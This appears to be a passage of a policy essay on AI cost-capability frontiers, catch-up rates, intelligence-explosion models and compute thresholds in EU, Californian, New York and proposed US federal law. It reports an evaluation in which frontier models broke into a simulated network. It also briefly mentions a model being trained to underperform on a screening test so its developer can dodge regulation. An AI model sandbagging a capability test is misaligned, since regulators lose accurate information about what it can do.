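The formula also assumes that every part of the cost falls at the same rate. In a July study of this kind of work, METR (2026) had agents attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR reports that experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and cheaper tokens don't make experiments cheaper. Suppose experiments account for $2,400 of the $3,000, and their cost falls only as fast as the cost of hardware, by a factor of 1.43 a year. The total then takes more than 12 years to reach $30, however fast token costs fall. This estimate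 is probably too pessimistic, since METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently and a better setup would cost much less.

For some work, the date on which AI becomes cheaper than people depends on the budget. In the same study, METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1% improvement in training speed. Agents made their easiest gains first and then slowed down. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which people catch up with an agent, and estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000 after runs that cost more than $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR checked it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, so one of them might be the better buy on a budget of $1,000, but a human team would be better on $50,000. The $2,500 estimate is very rough and rests partly on two interviews.

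A forecast for such work has to specify how much progress is wanted as well as the task. The first 1% could become affordable soon and the next 20% much later. People working with agents may also do better than people or agents alone, but METR did not test this.

### When many groups can train it

The lag formula also works for training compute, with the catch-up rate as *d*. Suppose the first system that can do X took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a smaller group can use only 10²⁴. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, the group can train its own system that does X two years after the first.

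A fixed budget also buys more compute each year as chips improve. Greenblatt puts this at about 1.35× a year, which shortens the lag to 1.8 years. If the compute requirement falls only 3× a year, the lag is 3.3 years. Epoch AI describes a worry that soon after leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves. The formula gives a rough estimate of how long that would take.

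The lag is longer for a group that has no stronger model to distill from. If somebody publishes the weights of a model that does X, nobody needs to repeat the training, so the relevant date is the release date.

### AI research that speeds itself up

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved software makes the systems better researchers or lets more of them run, and progress accelerates without extra hardware. A forecast of this needs to track both frontiers, because the absolute frontier determines how good the best AI researcher is, and the cost-capability frontier determines how many copies a company can run on its chips.

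In his post on effective compute for Redwood Research, Greenblatt imagines that when AI takes over all the research at a company, the company can run 20,000 copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to a million researchers nearly as good as the best humans. His median estimate is that effective compute would then grow a millionfold in a year. If the company divided the gain between number, speed and quality as he proposes, it would have 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about six standard deviations above the human range.

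If a millionfold gain applied only to known capabilities, the company could train an equally good model with a millionth of the compute. By the square-root rule, that model would cost about a thousandth as much to run. The company would again have 20 million copies working at the original speed, but none would be better than the first. A billion researchers of the same ability might help little if they all had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, but researchers who chose better experiments could make progress even with a fixed supply of chips.

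#### The threshold

Models of this feedback loop use a parameter *r*, the returns to software research, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. When AI does the research, doubling efficiency roughly doubles research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, so the next doubling takes less time. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

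Estimates of *r* fall both above and below 1, according to Epoch AI's overview. They come mostly from dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so any error in the measured rate of software progress causes an error in *r*. Earlier estimates used a rate of 3× a year. Ho now thinks the rate is nearer 10× and says this should raise *r* several-fold. If research effort is unchanged, however, *r* rises only by a factor of log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1.

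The kind of progress matters more than this correction. The table below assumes that research effort grows 2.4× a year, the rate Tadepalli gives for research staff at leading companies. The splits are invented to show the arithmetic.

| How to read a measured gain of 10× a year | Gain that research alone brings at the frontier | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| All of it carries over to new capabilities | 10× | 2.6 |
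| Only 3× carries over, and the rest is catch-up | 3× | 1.3 |
| 3× carries over, but half of that (on a log scale) needs ever larger training runs | 1.7× | 0.6 |

The same measurement can therefore imply an explosion or a slowdown. Counting the growth in research computing as part of the effort would lower all three values.

#### If the progress is mostly catch-up

Distillation is the clearest case, because student models seldom surpass their teachers. Fast catch-up through distillation would not make the best AI researcher any better.

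It would still give the company more copies, because the company already owns the teacher model. Gains from this part of the loop may run out first. Greenblatt suspects that efficiency at a known capability is easier to improve at the start but can improve less overall than the frontier can.

#### If the progress mostly depends on scale

If most past gains came from using a few inventions, such as the Transformer, in ever larger training runs, those gains would stop when training compute stopped growing. Historical rates of progress would then overstate what AI researchers could do in a software intelligence explosion, where hardware is assumed to be fixed. Ho argues that existing estimates make an explosion look more likely than it is because none of the models he knows of includes growing training runs as a source of software progress.

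Dependence on scale also makes research more expensive. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. If researchers can only test an idea at full size, a million extra researchers would mostly compete for time on the same computers.

There are good arguments on the other side. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. AIs doing research might keep improving the data without larger training runs, for example by building better environments for reinforcement learning. They might also find many small improvements that work at any scale, or methods that look unremarkable in small tests but do very well at a scale the company can already afford. Ho replies that if these were easy to find, people would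 probably have found them, but he accepts that a vast number of AI researchers might succeed where people haven't.

Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he previously thought, but he does not rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. Greenblatt's median for the first year after full automation is six orders of magnitude. Some of the difference is because Greenblatt assumes the company goes as fast as it can, but the two also disagree about how much a company could achieve without more hardware.

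#### A model that separates the two quantities

Cunningham and colleagues treat efficiency and capability as separate variables in their model, so it can show where the loop would break. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, which is a fixed-score measure. By one such measure, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Capability depends on both efficiency and training compute.

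Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

*a* + *b* × *k* > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The letter *a* is the effect of efficiency on the discovery of further improvements, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and *k* is the effect of efficiency on capability. With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.8, the sum *a* + *bk* is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If half as much of the efficiency gain reaches the frontier, *k* is 0.4, the sum is 0.8 and the acceleration fades. The value of *k* is low if catch-up is fast but the frontier advances little, or if a design cannot benefit from better algorithms without more compute.

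In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point of capability raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and on which the best models currently gain about 15 points a year. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, which is below the threshold but appears to be rising.

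Self-reports are a weak basis for this number because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a July note about the paper for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed data, compute and experiments as possible bottlenecks but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

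### What timeline models take as input

Many models of AI timelines multiply training compute by software efficiency and estimate when the product will be large enough to reach some milestone. Their estimates are sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but the AI Futures Project reports that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for faster growth in compute and algorithms. These models should use the rate of software progress at the absolute frontier, because a catch-up rate would make their dates too early.

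The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses effective compute. Its December 2025 model forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The project extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. Those time horizons, the model's main input, are close to a measure of the absolute frontier and do not include price. In most of the model's simulations, software contributed more of the progress toward AGI than compute did, so the nature of software progress matters to the forecast.

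The project has since added two inputs that reflect cost. The update by the AI Futures Project (2026) gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and also uses the revenue of the leading AI company. A company has a limited number of chips, so an AI that needed too many to run would give little uplift. Customers also would not pay for an AI that cost more than it was worth.

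Using the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts current uplift at 2×, the level for an Automated Coder at 20×, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With the 3.5-month doubling time the project derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, it would take 15 months. Both estimates depend on how well engineers can judge their own speed.

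In the full model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the capabilities index, whether it comes from chips or software. The project sets that number so that the index grows at its present rate of 15 points a year. This partly protects the forecast from an overestimated software rate, because each tenfold increase would then add fewer points. But if the model credits software with gains that came from larger training runs, it will predict too much progress for a company whose chips are fixed. The 2026 update reduces a related error by simulating the training runs a company needs before it can benefit from new algorithms, which lowers the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

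For the period after AI takes over the research, the project relies on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Progress can speed up without more chips if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The project contrasts this with Davidson and Tom Houlden's approach, which relies mainly on how much more efficient AI systems have become at reaching the same performance. If software improvements mostly made old capabilities cheaper, that efficiency measure would rise quickly while research taste hardly changed.

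## Which frontier compute thresholds track

Forecasters can use whichever frontier suits their question, but a law needs a rule that companies can check for themselves. Several laws set a training compute threshold, which works as long as it separates models that need supervision from models that don't. Whether it does depends on who reaches a dangerous capability first and how soon others follow.

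### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short model. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. The price performance of chips, *fₕ*, determines how many FLOP the money buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, *fₐ*, determines what those FLOP achieve:

performance = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*))

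Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the richest developers.

Suppose the score is 50 + 10 × log₁₀(*E* × *C*), where *C* is a developer's compute and *E* is efficiency, which grows tenfold a year. Three developers have 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and a dangerous capability appears at a score of 75.

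| | Small (1 unit) | Medium (10) | Large (100) | Who has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Nobody |
| Year 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 | Large |
| Year 2 | 70 | 80 | 90 | Large and medium |
| Year 3 | 80 | 90 | 100 | All three |

The large developer gets the capability first and stays 20 points ahead of the small one even as the capability spreads. A law covering only developers with more than 50 units would cover every developer that has the capability in year 1, but only one of the three that have it in year 3.

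Pilz and colleagues therefore think oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Governments can use the years before a capability spreads to require evaluations, share information and build defenses. A leading model might find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This approach works less well in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders.

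Real leads may be larger than in the table, because the biggest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. The lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. It also shrinks when a leader publishes its model's weights, because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

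### The argument that modest models catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT expect the lead from higher training spending to shrink. Their working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, summarized in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), compares two developers who both start with a $1,000 training budget. One raises its spending 3.6-fold every year and the other never raises it, while chips and algorithms improve for both.

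The result depends on how loss responds to compute. In scaling laws, loss falls toward a floor that no amount of compute can get below. A simplified version is

loss = floor + (*E* × *C*)^(−*α*)

Suppose *α* is 0.15 and *E* grows fourfold a year, which is what algorithms that double in efficiency every eight months and chips that double every two years would give together. The gap in loss between the two developers then changes as follows:

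| Year | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the follower's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 605 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 366,000 | 0.11 |

The gap grows for about three and a half years and then closes, even though the leader outspends the follower by an ever larger factor. Both developers are approaching the same floor, so the leader has less and less room to improve.

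In the logarithmic model behind the first table, by contrast, a leader that raised its spending 3.6-fold a year would extend its lead by 5.6 points every year. The two arguments therefore differ mainly over which curve describes useful capability. Loss has a floor, but a small difference in loss may still go with a large difference in what models can do. After ten years in the example, the follower's loss above the floor is still almost seven times the leader's. The MIT researchers reply that as the losses converge, a user needs to see more and more text to tell the two models apart.

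They also list conditions under which their result might fail, including training on synthetic data, new methods that teach models skills beyond imitating people, and direct competition, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. The assumption that better algorithms help every budget equally is another weak point. In Gundlach's own experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, the gain from using Transformers grew with scale, which favors the developer with more compute.

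### How far open and small models trail

The newest scores fit the MIT argument on older tests and Pilz and colleagues' model on harder ones. When Artificial Analysis made its index harder in October, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B grew from 9 points to 37, and closed models also pulled further ahead of open-weight ones. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on an expensive gaming graphics card. The gap for models that people can run at home therefore looked nearly closed in August and very wide two months later, though the models had not changed.

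The MIT researchers had warned that convergence on a benchmark may reflect the benchmark's ceiling. Their own evidence from commercial models also came from Artificial Analysis, and they call it suggestive but sparse.

Small models soon match scores that only the leading models could reach before. DeepSeek's small V4 Flash, for example, passed the December 2025 record on ARC-AGI-2 less than eight months later. Small models can therefore trail the leaders by a wide margin on the hardest tasks and still match what the leaders could do the previous year. For dangerous capabilities, this catching up matters more than the remaining gap, because a capability is still dangerous after the leading models have surpassed it.

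Open models are an imperfect test of either argument. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot spend far more than $1,000 on training, and everyone else gets their models only when the companies choose to publish the weights.

### What a fixed threshold does

The lag formula from the previous section also shows how long a fixed threshold keeps covering a capability. The threshold takes the place of the smaller group's compute, and the result is the time until the compute needed drops below it:

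| First reached at | Threshold | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 9 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |

The three rates span most published estimates of the catch-up rate. Catch-up in the last row is probably too fast, because a very small model may lack the capacity for the task however well it is trained. The fastest column also assumes that followers can learn from a stronger model.

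Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5× a year. If the largest run today takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator that wants to cover only the leaders should set the threshold at around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. If the regulator instead wants to cover every new model that can do what today's leader does, and the catch-up rate is 10× a year, the threshold in two years should be 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2,500 times lower.

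A fixed threshold serves neither goal. Over time it covers more models that are far behind the leaders, while the best model just below it improves every year. The best exempt model at any time marks a budget-capped frontier, with the budget measured in FLOP. A regulator who wants to know what the law leaves out should track that frontier.

Cheaper chips complicate this further, because the laws set their thresholds in FLOP, not dollars. If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, as Greenblatt estimates, the same run would cost $2.5 million five years later. Better chips thus bring smaller companies under the laws, while better algorithms let developers reach known capabilities with less compute than the threshold.

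### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of those rules. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

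The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the guidelines. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. But one unnamed model in the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters and is above it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text. A model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech or play chess is exempt. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter duties for free and open-source releases.

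The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

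These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

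#### A moving standard behind a fixed number

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a level the Commission expects to rise. The legal standard therefore follows the absolute frontier, but the compute threshold that triggers the presumption stays at 10²⁵ until it is amended.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission counts such measures as part of the required mitigation. If the Commission agrees that the model is well behind the most advanced models, the extra duties end.

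Suppose a model in 2026 is among the best in the world and can help with a serious cyberattack. A 2028 model with the same abilities could fall outside the definition, because the best models by then can do much more. The later model would be no safer than the first, although defenses may have improved in the meantime.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as the safeguard for risky models that the threshold leaves out. But the model's capabilities or impact must still be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A cheap model that is less capable than the leading ones could qualify only through its impact, for example because very many people use it.

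The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and it may add benchmarks as further criteria. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that the 10²⁵ threshold is under review. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, makes this review a priority for the year and gives lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The threshold may therefore change before the Commission decides how to judge a model's capabilities directly.

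#### How the Commission counts

Providers may estimate compute from the number of chips and hours or from the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. As a general rule they should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but there are exceptions:

| Compute spent on | Does it count toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Anything that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
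| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | No |

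If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

Of the three ways to count a student's compute, the Commission thus chose the student's own run plus the synthetic data. Adding the data rarely changes whether a model crosses the threshold, since a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would have to write about 50 trillion tokens for the data alone to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the teacher's training compute would make a much larger difference. Inkling-Small, for example, is well below the threshold by the earlier estimates but would be above it if its teacher's training counted.

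DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) tells companies that distilled and compressed versions of a model must take into account the compute used to create the original. This is right for compressed copies, which keep the original's weights, but the Commission's list states the opposite for distillation.

The law firm may have had another passage in mind. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The duties that apply to a company's large model could therefore also cover a small version the company distills from it. It isn't clear whether this holds when the small model has its own pre-training run.

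When one company modifies another's model, the Commission normally regards the modifier as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Thinking Machines probably used about that much compute to pre-train Inkling-Small.

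A modification can change a model a lot while using far less than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek turned an Alibaba model into its 32B distilled reasoning model with about 800,000 examples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of the estimated compute used to train the original. DLA Piper reports similar cases, in which fine-tuning well below the one-third threshold quickly had a material effect on capabilities. The Commission concedes that few current modifications reach the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. It could still act on smaller modifications, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

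### The American threshold of 10²⁶

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Its full set of duties, including publishing a safety framework, applies to developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and legislators changed their minds about how it should treat distillation. The version that passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half its peak speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause could apply to distilled models that used less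 than a twentieth of the compute in the main threshold.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces that version, and its definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law no longer covers a student model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, however strong its teacher. It also doesn't cover a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

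Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

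Under one exception in that definition, information from a model doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the public can get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A leading developer therefore can't use the exception just because capabilities have spread to free open-weight models, though it could if the information were in a textbook.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026, would also apply to models above 10²⁶ operations. The bill defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Very large developers would have to let a licensed independent organization assess how they manage risk.

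| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | Teacher's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text | Not counted |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None, and the Commission can designate smaller models | Not counted |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million annual revenue | Not mentioned |
| New York, 2026 text | 10²⁶ | Full duties above $500 million annual revenue | Not mentioned |
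| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | Main duties above $50 million revenue and from $1 billion AI spending, over three years | Not mentioned |

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware.

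These instructions conflict if a dangerous capability stays dangerous. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same capability, so a threshold that includes every risky model has to come down. If a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today needs 10²⁵ next year, the official couldn't lower the threshold to cover the new models, and Congress would have to pass another law. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the purpose is to supervise the leaders, or if society has adapted well enough that last year's capabilities no longer present catastrophic risk. A rule that thresholds can only rise does assure small developers that the law won't later expand to include them.

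### Harm from the strongest models and from cheap ones

Simulated cyberattacks illustrate both kinds of risk. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favored the attacker, because the models ran without safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, only the newest models succeeded, which fits Pilz and colleagues' prediction that the leaders encounter dangerous capabilities first.

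The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. So once a model can do this, an attacker with access to it without safeguards needs little money. The main barriers are the developer's safeguards and its control over the weights, and supervision of the leading developers can cover both.

The attacks that people actually suffered that autumn used familiar methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September on, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, and their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

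A compute threshold does little about cheap open models. Many were probably trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and an attacker who has downloaded one can ignore any duty the law later places on its developer. A threshold could help with resold access, since a developer under supervision might have to show how it detects stolen or shared accounts. The most useful response to cheap attacks is better security among potential victims, which doesn't depend on AI law.

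### Compute as a first filter

Thresholds are easiest to defend as a way to decide which models to examine, rather than as a judgment of how dangerous a model is. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can estimate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested, and they need an estimate anyway to plan a very large training run.

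A compute threshold also helps regulators find the organizations that matter most for new capabilities. If large spenders encounter new dangers first, regulators can learn about those dangers early by supervising a handful of companies. An error in the threshold does limited harm to the supervision of leading companies, because they are far above it. A company whose model exceeds the threshold but isn't dangerous can contest the EU's presumption.

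The argument is much weaker for capabilities that already exist. Training compute does not indicate whether a model learned from a stronger one, how much its owner spends on running it, or what a small amount of fine-tuning has added. Compute thresholds also become a less useful filter if the MIT researchers are right and modest models approach the leaders. They conclude that rules aimed at large companies can work while those companies remain clearly ahead, and that the companies can use that time to design safety procedures before powerful models are widespread.

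The critics' best point is that a compute threshold works only for a limited time. It identifies the first developers to reach a dangerous capability, but stops identifying new ones within about nine months to two years for each factor of ten by which the first developers' training compute exceeded the threshold.

### Alternatives and additions

#### Capability tests

Capability tests measure what a law usually aims to regulate. For example, a regulator could require precautions from any developer whose model passes a test of whether it can help make biological weapons, whatever the model cost to train. Such a rule would track a fixed level of danger, and developers could not avoid it through distillation.

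Somebody has to decide which of the thousands of small models released every year to test. A cheap screening test could make the first cut, though a developer trying to avoid the law could train its model to do badly on it. Results also depend on the harness and the budget, as GPT-5.6 Sol's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first.

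Tests and thresholds can also work together. A compute threshold could determine which models get a full evaluation before release, while screening tests and reports of actual misuse could identify smaller models that also need one. The EU's power to designate models has this structure, but its standard would need to change from the capabilities of the most advanced models to a fixed level of danger.

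#### Company size

Revenue and spending are easier to audit than FLOP. They also help regulators cover distilled models, because a company that owns a frontier teacher model is usually large. A rule that covered every model from such a company would include its small student models too. None of the American texts has such a rule, since each still requires a model above 10²⁶ operations.

Size rules also have gaps. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing does not count as large under New York's text or the federal bill. It would meet the bill's spending test, but the bill also requires $50 million in revenue. A small company that fine-tunes a strong open model is outside both, however capable the resulting model is.

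#### Rules for students

New York's old clause dealt with distillation directly. It took the teacher's compute into account without adding it to the student's total, since adding it would have brought in every tiny distilled model. But the clause would have been hard to enforce, because developers often don't disclose distillation, and a foreign company that trains on an American model's answers has a strong incentive not to disclose it. The clause would have worked best against companies that distill their own models, and those companies are already under supervision.

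The MIT researchers suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well as chips, because chip controls alone may not be enough once small models become capable. These rules would address the causes of fast catch-up, but they would also restrict ordinary science, and a published method is about as hard to withdraw as published weights.

#### Tests that report cost

A test result usually shows whether a model can do something. Regulators also need to know how much it costs, because the cost determines how many people could misuse the model. Evaluators could report the score at several budgets, the share of attempts that succeed and the cost per success. In the AI Security Institute's $168 example, every completed run succeeded, so the cost per success was close to the cost per run. A model that succeeded once in 50 tries at the same price would cost $8,400 per success, and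 an attacker might trigger alarms on most of the failures.

Repeating the test on the best open-weight models every few months would show when a capability passes from a few companies to everyone. For a dangerous capability, this date matters more than any developer's training compute. Until then, governments can limit misuse by supervising the companies that own the capable models. Pilz and colleagues and the MIT researchers both foresee that governments will afterwards need defenses against people who already have the capability.
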